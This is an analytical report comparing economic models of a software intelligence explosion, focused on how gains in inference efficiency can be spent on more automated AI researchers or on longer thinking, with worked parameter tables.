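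Forethought's 2025 analysis distinguishes two kinds of software progress. An efficiency improvement lets a new system use less compute to do roughly what an old one did. A capability improvement lets it do something new or do the old work better. The step from GPT-3.5 to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly an efficiency improvement, while GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a capability improvement. Developers can use gains in training efficiency for either kind of improvement, by making the same system for less money or a better system for the same money.

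For language models, Forethought starts from an estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. In an informal analysis, the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months. The first estimate probably understates the pace of progress because it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, prompting and other work after pretraining, while the second probably overstates it because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chooses a value between the two and assumes that training and inference efficiency both double about every six months.

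Six months is close to the seven-month doubling time implied by the rate Tadepalli uses. However, using one figure for both runtime and training efficiency assumes that they improve at the same rate. If runtime efficiency doubled every four months and training efficiency every eight, the number of copies would grow eightfold a year, rather than the fourfold implied by a six-month doubling time.

Forethought estimates r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles twice a year and cumulative effort doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 2/1.5, or about 1.3. The main estimate comes from image recognition, where r had a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

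Forethought then adjusts for what this estimate leaves out. It raises r by up to a factor of two for improvements that combine with better training, such as agent software and methods that let models think faster. Capability improvements could raise r by another factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Growing hardware also contributed to past software progress, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a software intelligence explosion.

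In this model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes one month, ten doublings take 4.8 months in total at r = 1.4 and 2.7 months at r = 2.8. So applying one of the two factors of two would nearly halve the time. Neither factor is based on a direct measurement.

Cheaper inference can enter this calculation by raising efficiency, by letting models think faster, and it may also raise capability if models use the savings to think for longer. The analysis has no rule for dividing one saving among these uses. If a company uses all of a tenfold gain for longer thinking, it gets no extra copies, so a modeller who applies the full gain to both capability and the number of copies counts it twice.

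### Cheaper inference as more copies

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, avoids double counting by treating every gain as an increase in the number of copies. Better training would normally make each copy better, but the paper's baseline converts all of that improvement into lower running costs. It also assumes that companies use all additional inference hardware to run more copies, with the same compute for each one.

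Their evidence on running costs is that a version of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, while a model that scored higher on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04 less than three years later. This 500-fold fall is roughly tenfold a year, about as fast as effective training compute was growing. They therefore treat a tenfold gain in effective training compute as roughly equivalent to a tenfold cut in running costs. They multiply this tenfold annual improvement by the 2.5-fold annual growth in inference hardware to get the 25-fold annual growth in AI labour.

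One of their footnotes gives a less generous conversion. A developer can halve the cost of each token by halving the size of the network. The optimal amount of training data also falls by about half, so training the smaller network takes only a quarter of the compute. By this reasoning, a fourfold gain in training is equivalent to a twofold cut in running costs, and a tenfold gain to a cut of about 3.2-fold. AI labour would then grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. That is still far faster than the growth in human research effort, which they put at 4% a year or less.

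MacAskill and Moorhouse present their baseline as an underestimate. They say a company could double each researcher's reasoning time by using twice the inference compute, and they expect companies to use their gains wherever they are most productive. Their example of quality mattering more than numbers is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov defeated tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from strong players. Kasparov's advantage, however, came from skill rather than extra time to think. They also do not estimate how much the extra reasoning time would add to the 25-fold figure.

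Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same assumption as an equation. Total research labour is

L = H + A·K_inf / m

where H is human labour, A is the quality of algorithms, K_inf is inference compute and m is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when such systems first appear. (They write c where this formula has m, but c already stands for the exchange rate between training and inference.)

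If K_inf is a million times m and A starts at 1, a company has a million AI researchers. When A rises to 10, it has ten million. If the company instead keeps a million and gives each one ten times as much compute, 10m replaces m in the formula, and L returns to a million plus the humans. In this equation, longer thinking can only reduce labour, no matter how much it improves the work.

A footnote adds that if AI's intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows, explosive growth in A would make its intelligence grow explosively too. But the added intelligence would be a result of the explosion, and would not feed back into L and speed up research.

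### Copies and experiments

Whitfill and Wu go further than a simple count of copies, because their model also includes experiments. Labour combines with research compute, K_res, to give research effort:

F = [γ·K_res^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, a shortage eventually stops extra labour from helping.

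Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute in arithmetic operations, σ was 2.58. When they measured it by the number of experiments it could run near the scale of the latest training run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportion.

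If labour and experiments have equal weight, and cheaper inference multiplies a company's labour by ten while its experiments stay the same, its research effort rises 4.6-fold when σ = 2.58 and doesn't rise when σ = 0.

The choice also changes the condition for accelerating growth. If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual one, λ > β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

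Their data can't show which version is right. They have 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data, and they assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite another estimate for that year, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different constant ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the estimate for large experiments.

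In the version with large experiments, better thinking could change x, the benefit of extrapolating from small runs. The number of useful experiments is x·K_res/K_tra, where K_res is research compute and K_tra is training compute. A company with equal amounts of each can run one experiment at full scale. If it can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can run 1,000 of them.

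Whitfill and Wu keep x constant. If longer reasoning let AI researchers extrapolate from runs a tenth as large as before, x and the number of useful experiments would both rise tenfold. This would be a one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck for good, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation as models grew.

### Estimates from one efficiency, a workforce from the other

Chan and colleagues derive the same condition, r > 1, whether A measures runtime efficiency or training efficiency, but the value of r may differ between the two. They acknowledge that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, while the size of the workforce depends most directly on runtime efficiency. Nobody knows how similar the returns to research are under the two measures.

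The same mismatch appears in their forecast. They average estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If runtime efficiency has the same λ and initial doubling time as training efficiency, but improvements become harder to find more quickly (β = 1.6), each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and nine take more than six years. This value of β is invented, but no published measurement rules it out. Runtime improvements could also be easier to find than training improvements, in which case the forecast would be too slow.

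The estimates are uncertain even for training efficiency. The 90% credible interval for r in one of the three fields runs from 0.38 to 2.71. An average λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ at 1 or below. Chan and colleagues warn that compute and software grew together in the past, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from compute.

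Chan and colleagues base the growth of the workforce itself on running costs. They cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, fixed spending could support 100 times as many automated researchers after eight months to just over two years. Part of the decline comes from hardware. At the 3.2-fold annual rate for software alone, the same growth would take about four years.

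Recent work by Davidson and others defines A as computational efficiency, which avoids the question of how to measure intelligence. Ord regards the labour explosion in such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent at any time, and the best plan presumably includes research on both efficiency and intelligence. Ord therefore concludes that nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence.

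The lower bound depends on extra copies remaining useful. If there is a limit to how many researchers can work in parallel, as Trammell argues, the extra copies that cheaper inference allows eventually stop adding to progress, and a model in which they always help overestimates progress.

(Ord also uses the letter r differently. His r is the exponent on A after he substitutes AI labour into the research equation, or 1 + λ − β. Both versions equal 1 when λ = β, but they differ elsewhere. In Forethought's example of AIs that write papers, λ/β is about 1.7 and Ord's exponent is about 1.4.)

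Ord's own analysis suggests that longer thinking can slow growth in a way that counting copies misses. He shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time, the time it takes AI to build and deploy a successor, rapidly approaches zero. If a generation takes 70 days, with 60 for training and ten for sequential thinking, making each step of thinking take ten times as long would extend it to 160 days. Cheaper tokens would not shorten it, but a model that generated them ten times faster would bring it back to 70.

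### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has a separate variable for researcher quality. It divides AI research into two skills. Coding determines how fast a company can run experiments, and research taste (also called research judgement) determines how much the company gains from each one.

One forecast has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and AI can do all the research. In the third, AI researchers improve their successors until AI approaches the limits of intelligence or progress slows.

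Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. The model then uses the standard research equation with λ = 1. An AI's taste rises as a power of effective training compute:

taste ∝ (software efficiency × training compute)^q

The exponent q measures how quickly taste improves as models become better trained. If training compute and the rate of experiments stay fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency, S, is proportional to S^(q−β). Progress therefore accelerates through taste alone if q exceeds β, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

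With q = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by 41% and makes further progress 32% harder, so the next doubling takes 7% less time. With β = 0.6 instead, progress gets 52% harder and the next doubling takes 7% more time. The AI Futures Project considers taste a better guide to a software intelligence explosion than the efficiency trends in earlier models, and the fastest takeoffs in its simulations usually involve a taste-only singularity.

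A company's inference budget has no direct effect on taste in this model. If the company uses 100 times as many tokens to choose each experiment, the formula gives the same taste. Inference compute can speed up coding, but faster coding helps less and less once experiments are the bottleneck. Better software can raise taste by increasing effective training compute, but the formula does not distinguish training improvements from runtime improvements.

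The cost of inference affects when the first stage ends, because an Automated Coder has to replace a company's programmers at a practical cost. In one of the modellers' examples, a company might have a system in 2031 that could replace its programmers only at great expense, and a true Automated Coder in 2035. Cheaper inference would shorten that four-year gap.

The model also extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. If horizons have grown partly because developers let models use more tokens, this method overstates how much training and software contributed. The modeller who gave the example believes that most recent gains did not come from inference scaling, and says that someone who disagreed would assume slower growth in time horizons.

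An earlier takeoff simulation, described in *Pseudocode for the model*, represents taste much like repeated sampling. Each research team draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the greatest expected benefit for the time it takes. A team with T = 1 runs a typical experiment, while a team with T = 9 runs one that is on average better than 90% of the pool.

In the simulation, better AI speeds up the design, programming and analysis of experiments, but T stays fixed. A modeller could connect T to inference by assuming that cheaper tokens let a team consider more experiments. The simulated teams know the expected benefit of every experiment they draw, whereas real researchers have to predict it. If its predictions were poor, a team that considered nine experiments might do little better than one that picked at random.

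### Capability and inference compute as separate inputs

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to separating how good AI researchers are from how much compute they use. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is again the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Together with training compute, it determines AI capability, C. Further algorithmic progress then depends on C, human labour, experimental compute and inference compute, K.

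They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If no other input grows, progress accelerates when

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to A) > 1

For example, if r is 1.2, a 1% rise in capability increases research effort by 1.5%, and a 1% rise in A increases capability by 0.5%, then the product is 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.9 and progress eventually fades. If a 1% rise in capability instead increases research effort by 2%, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

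Unlike Chan and colleagues' training case, this approach doesn't require converting capability into a number of equivalent researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15% to sustain an acceleration. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback was therefore too weak, although it seems to be getting stronger.

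Software that reduces only the compute needed for inference is still not included in A. A modeller could count it as additional K, because the same chips would do more work, but K combines the number of agents with how long each one thinks. Cunningham and colleagues say that capability and inference compute clearly interact, and that slow growth in inference compute could limit research if a more capable model needs much more of it. They do not specify the form of that interaction.

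This makes the 9% figure hard to interpret. Coding agents became more capable while researchers also gave them many more tokens. If part of the productivity gain came from those extra tokens, better models alone contributed less than 9%. In a software intelligence explosion, inference hardware stays fixed, so gains from extra tokens would continue only if runtime efficiency kept improving.

Inference spending also affects the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, weighting each research input by its share of spending. They found no public data on the share that goes to inference.

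As a plausible example, suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, staff 2.5-fold and experimental compute 3.3-fold, all within or close to the cited estimates. If staff account for 40% of spending and experiments for 60%, r is about 1.16. If inference is included with 20% of the budget and tenfold annual growth, leaving 30% for staff and 50% for experiments, r falls to about 0.94, because research effort has grown faster for the same growth in algorithmic efficiency.

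AI may also improve runtime efficiency sooner than training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as optimizing inference, and less with work such as designing new network architectures. This could produce a growth spurt that ends when the easy improvements run out. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, further work on it can at most double its speed. A takeoff could then begin with rapid growth in the number of automated researchers while their quality improved more slowly, which a model with a single software variable can't represent.

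### The models compared

Of these takeoff models, only Davidson's has an explicit setting that lets more compute on a task make up for less training. None has a variable for how much a given AI model's research improves when it thinks for longer.

| Model | Number of researchers | Quality of researchers | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model for Coefficient Giving | Runtime compute divided by the amount one worker needs | Share of tasks AI can do, which depends on effective training compute | Can replace some training, but doesn't improve work on tasks AI can already do |
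| Forethought | Copies, which increase with runtime efficiency | Capability gains, counted as an equivalent gain in efficiency | Longer thinking reduces the effective number; faster thinking is part of an adjustment to r |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Copies, which increase with lower running costs and more hardware | Constant in the baseline | Constant, with longer reasoning mentioned as an alternative |
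| Whitfill and Wu | A·K_inf/m | No effect on research | Fixed when AI researchers first appear |
| Chan and colleagues, runtime case | Proportional to A | Constant | Falls as A rises, for work of the same standard |
| Chan and colleagues, training case | Constant | Rises with A, and effective labour is assumed to rise in proportion | No separate variable |
| Efficiency model that Ord discusses | Compute multiplied by A | Constant | Falls as A rises, for work of the same standard |
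| AI Futures Project | Coding labour, which affects the rate of experiments | Research taste, which depends on effective training compute | No effect on taste |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of inference compute, K | Capability, C | Part of K, not separated from the number of agents |

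## A model in which cheaper inference buys both number and quality

A small change to the standard research equation lets a company choose between more researchers and longer thinking. The resulting model is only an illustration, and several of its parameter values are guesses chosen to show which assumptions determine the result.

### Dividing the inference budget

Let C be the hardware on which a company runs its automated researchers and B the runtime efficiency of its software. Together they supply BC units of thinking. If each researcher uses i units, the company can run

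N = BC/i

researchers. One unit is the least a researcher needs to do the job at all. Let q(i) be the quality of a researcher who uses i units, with q(1) = 1. Number and quality now replace E^λ in the research equation, and runtime efficiency takes the place of software quality:

dB/dt = B^(1−β) N^λ q(i)^μ

The exponent μ describes how strongly progress responds to quality. If μ = λ, a researcher twice as good is worth exactly two ordinary ones. If μ = 1, doubling everyone's quality doubles the rate of progress.

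Suppose each researcher thinks 1% longer. The company can then run about 1% fewer researchers, which slows progress by λ%. If the extra thinking raises quality by ε%, progress speeds up by με%. Longer thinking pays until these effects cancel out, at

ε = λ/μ

Here ε is the elasticity of quality with respect to thinking. If quality rises logarithmically, so that q = 1 + a ln(i), this elasticity is a/(1 + a ln(i)). Setting it equal to λ/μ gives the best amount of thinking, i*:

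ln(i*) = μ/λ − 1/a

If λ = 0.4 (the rough value from the pandoc experiment), μ = 2 and a = 0.5, then ln(i*) = 5 − 2 = 3, and i* is about 20. The company runs a twentieth as many researchers as it could, but each is 2.5 times as good. Having fewer researchers cuts progress to 30%, and their better quality multiplies it by 6.25, so research runs about 1.9 times as fast as at i = 1.

With a million units of thinking to divide, the choices look like this:

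| Units each (i) | Researchers (N) | Quality (q) | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

A company that misjudges the best amount fivefold in either direction loses only about a tenth of its speed. The parameters matter much more:

| Change | Best i | Quality | Speed, compared with i = 1 |
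|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| μ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| a = 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| λ = 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| λ = 1.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The large gain depends on μ = 2, which means doubling quality makes progress four times as fast. That could happen if better researchers chose better experiments and learned more from each one, but it is a strong assumption. At μ = 1, the gain from longer thinking is only 2%. At λ = 1.4, the average estimate that Chan and colleagues use, extra researchers are so valuable that the company should keep each one's thinking to the minimum.

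### Why further savings buy number

B does not appear in the formula for i*, so if runtime efficiency rises tenfold, the company should run ten times as many researchers, still with 20 units each. Quality stays at 2.5, and the growth rate of B is proportional to B^(λ−β), as it would be without any choice about thinking time. Progress is 1.9 times as fast at every level of B, but it still accelerates only if λ is above β.

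Suppose β is 0.3 and the first doubling of B takes a year at i = 1. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, and ten doublings take about seven and a half years. At i = 20, the first doubling takes 6.4 months and ten take about four years, but each still takes 93% as long as the last. If β is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, whatever the value of i.

The gain in speed is available only once. A company that already runs reasoning models at length has some or all of it, so multiplying that company's present pace by 1.9 would count at least part of the gain twice.

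This result depends on λ staying constant as the number of researchers grows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a reason λ might fall. They divided 100 agents into teams of different sizes and kept the best team's result. Ten teams of ten did best on three tasks, and two teams of 50 did best on a fourth. A hundred separate agents and one team of 100 did worse on all four.

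Their explanation is that the best of N attempts has an expected score of roughly

average + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The second term rises more slowly than any power of N. If research worked this way, λ would shrink as the number of researchers grew. The condition ε = λ/μ would then imply longer thinking at larger budgets, and i* would rise with B.

### A cap on the number of researchers

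In the extreme case, extra researchers stop helping once the company reaches its limit on parallel work. *AIRA_2* gives a small example from machine-learning competitions. After 24 hours, its system ranked at the 57th percentile of human entrants with one worker, the 71st with four and the 72nd with eight. After 72 hours, four workers and eight performed about equally well. Each worker had its own chip, so going from four chips to eight added little.

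Suppose the cap is 50,000 researchers, the number the company would choose in the example anyway. Every later gain in runtime efficiency goes into longer thinking, so i rises in proportion to B. With logarithmic returns, the growth rate of B is proportional to

B^(−β) × (1 + a ln(i))^μ

Quality rises only with the logarithm of B, so any positive β eventually slows growth. Growth accelerates only while q is below μa/β, which is 3.3 when β = 0.3. Quality starts at 2.5 and reaches 3.3 after B has risen about fivefold. Growth is then only 8% faster than when the cap took effect, and it slows from there.

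If β were zero, even logarithmic returns could sustain acceleration. Ord shows that growth following dA/dt = A log(A) is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. It does reach infinity in finite time if the logarithm is raised to a power above 1, as it is here with μ = 2. The β = 0 case has some relevance because METR's NanoGPT results fit a β close to zero, at least over a narrow range.

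The outlook changes if quality follows a power law, q = i^θ. Under the cap, quality grows as B^θ, research effort as B^(μθ), and growth accelerates if μθ is above β. With μ = 2 and β = 0.3, θ has to exceed 0.15. The table shows the growth rate of B as a multiple of its value when the cap took effect:

| Rise in B since then | No cap | Cap, logarithmic quality | Cap, θ = 0.1 | Cap, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
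| 10-fold | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

The time horizons AISI measured grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the token budget. For θ to reach 0.15, research quality would have to rise as the fourth root of the time horizon, so an agent that could finish tasks 16 times as long would do research twice as well. Nobody has measured this relationship, though it doesn't sound demanding. The horizons also come from cybersecurity tasks that let an agent check its work as it goes.

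With a power law and no cap, there is also no intermediate balance between number and quality. If μθ is below λ, the company should run as many researchers as possible, each doing the minimum amount of thinking. If μθ is above λ, it should concentrate its compute on fewer and fewer researchers until the power law no longer holds.

### When baseline quality rises too

So far, a researcher using one unit of thinking has always had a quality of 1. Distilling long reasoning into new models could raise that baseline. Suppose baseline quality grows as B^φ, which makes total quality B^φ × (1 + a ln(i)). The best amount of thinking remains 20 units, since the new factor improves every choice equally. But research effort now grows as B^(λ+μφ), and progress accelerates if

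λ + μφ > β

With φ = 0.1, a tenfold rise in B makes every researcher 26% better. Research effort rises fourfold, compared with 2.5-fold from the increase in number alone. If β is 0.5, each doubling then takes 7% less time than the last, whereas with the increase in number alone each would take 7% longer. Each round of progress raises quality again, which makes quality part of the feedback loop.

Training methods also improve in other ways, so the rise in quality could be much larger. For one rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues count effective AI researchers as

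inference compute × capability^γ

They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from the exchange rate between training and inference. On the same scale, a 1% rise in training efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent of about 1% to 2% more researchers for each 1% gain in training efficiency. If training efficiency kept pace with runtime efficiency, φ would therefore be between 1 and 2.

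In this formula a better researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones, so μ equals λ. With both at 0.4, λ + μφ is between 0.8 and 1.2, far above the values of β used here. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. The estimate also includes every improvement in training, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of distillation.

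### Experiments that don't get cheaper

Suppose each researcher also needs experiments that use e units of hardware, however efficient inference becomes. The hardware now supports

N = C/(i/B + e)

researchers. As B rises, i/B shrinks and the number of researchers approaches C/e. Experiments therefore impose a cap of their own, even if any number of researchers could work in parallel.

They also change the best amount of thinking. When tokens are only a share s of the cost of each researcher, thinking 1% longer costs the company only s% of its researchers. The condition for the best choice becomes

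ε = sλ/μ

A company that has to pay for expensive experiments anyway should think harder about each one.

Let e be 80 and C be 10,000. At B = 1, a researcher using 20 units of thinking would cost 100, with 80% going to experiments, roughly the share METR found in its speedrun tests. But 20 units is no longer the best choice. With λ, μ and a as before, the best choices are:

| Runtime efficiency (B) | Units each | Researchers | Quality | Research effort, compared with the previous row |
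|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 38 | 3.6 | – |
| 10 | 1,020 | 55 | 4.5 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 6,900 | 67 | 5.4 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 51,000 | 76 | 6.4 | 1.5 times |

With β = 0.3, each tenfold rise in B has to double research effort to keep the growth rate steady. Without experiments, effort would rise 2.5-fold each time and progress would accelerate, but when experiments are included, progress slows from the start. Even this result is optimistic, because it assumes that thinking keeps improving quality on the same logarithmic curve up to 51,000 units.

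Over the long run, fixed experiment costs remove λ from every condition for acceleration:

| Case | Condition without experiment costs | Condition with fixed experiment costs |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic quality, no cap | λ > β | None, if β is positive |
| Logarithmic quality, cap on researchers | None, if β is positive | None, if β is positive |
| q = i^θ, cap on researchers | μθ > β | μθ > β, with less compute left for thinking |
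| Baseline quality grows as B^φ, no cap | λ + μφ > β | μφ > β |

With φ = 0.1, for instance, μφ is 0.2 and progress eventually slows, although it would have accelerated comfortably without the experiments.

The amount of hardware each experiment needs probably won't stay fixed. If software improvements cut that amount by a factor of the square root of B, the number of researchers would grow as the square root of B, and λ/2 would return to the conditions. The amount could also rise, because in one version of the model by Whitfill and Wu, useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If a company kept enlarging those runs, each researcher would need more hardware and the number of researchers could fall.

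### Which values have evidence behind them

| Parameter | Value used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| λ, returns to number | 0.4 | About 0.4 in one software experiment; 1.40 in the average that Chan and colleagues use |
| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.3 or 0.5 | Estimates of λ/β, mostly for training efficiency |
| a, returns to thinking | 0.5 | Many benchmark curves, but few from research |
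| μ, returns to quality | 2 | A guess |
| θ, power-law returns to thinking | 0.1 or 0.2 | Time horizons follow a power law, but nobody has measured research quality this way |
| φ, growth of baseline quality | 0.1 | A guess |
| e, cost of experiments | 80 | 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's speedrun runs |

The team experiments give a rough idea of how much extra compute can improve quality. On a machine learning task, letting an agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours scored 5.4 points more than one, using the same amount of compute as the single 12-hour agent. In the model, thinking time may therefore be better spent on a small team whose members share what they find than on one long session.

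A team of ten used ten times as much compute as a single agent. Wang and colleagues' average scores imply an elasticity of quality that ranged from about 0.06 on one task to 0.8 on a formal mathematics task. The elasticity was above 0.2, the break-even value when λ = 0.4 and μ = 2, on five of the 12 tasks. These estimates crudely treat a doubled score as doubled quality, but they suggest that the best balance between number and quality differs between research problems.

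Growth data are less useful for finding that balance. Tadepalli points out that a general technology level has no natural units, so data on its growth can be used to estimate ratios such as λ/β but not the separate exponents. The best amount of thinking depends on λ/μ, which those data don't provide.

Tadepalli's own model is the closest to this one. It also holds hardware fixed, and it has one condition for efficiency and another for the share of research tasks that AI can do. The efficiency condition corresponds to λ > β. Tadepalli estimates λ/β at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If λ is 0.4, that interval puts β between 0.16 and 0.89, so 0.3 and 0.5 are both plausible.

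Both of Tadepalli's conditions held in 49% of simulations, but that share depends on the chosen ranges and is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model treats better work at the same cost as an efficiency gain and leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether savings are better used for extra researchers or for longer thinking.

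### Why one software variable can fit the past and miss the future

Many takeoff models use a single variable for all software progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes reasoning methods like o1's in its software variable and makes AI labour proportional to that variable.

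A single variable that combines runtime and training efficiency can fit past data well because the two rose together. Suppose that the number of researchers is proportional to runtime efficiency, their quality is proportional to T^φ, where T is training efficiency, and research effort is proportional to number^λ × quality^μ, with λ = 0.4, μ = 2 and φ = 0.1. If both efficiencies rise tenfold, the increase in number multiplies research effort by 2.5 and the increase in quality multiplies it by 1.6, for a total of 4.0. A single variable A that also rises tenfold, with effort proportional to A^0.6, gives the same result.

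Now suppose that automated researchers raise either runtime efficiency or training efficiency tenfold and leave the other unchanged. A combined variable that weights the two equally rises 3.2-fold in either case, which implies that effort doubles. Effort actually rises 2.5-fold if the gain is in runtime efficiency and 1.6-fold if it is in training efficiency. The error is larger if the company has reached its cap on researchers and longer thinking no longer helps. A tenfold gain in runtime efficiency then adds nothing to effort, but the combined variable still implies a doubling.

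Past data also provide little evidence of how research responds to inference, because companies used so little inference for research until recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Most estimates of r are based on years when humans did the research, their number grew two- or threefold a year at most, and compute for experiments grew too. Cunningham and colleagues can estimate the returns to research from the ratio of two growth rates only while progress is steady, and they don't expect it to stay steady if AI starts to accelerate its own development.
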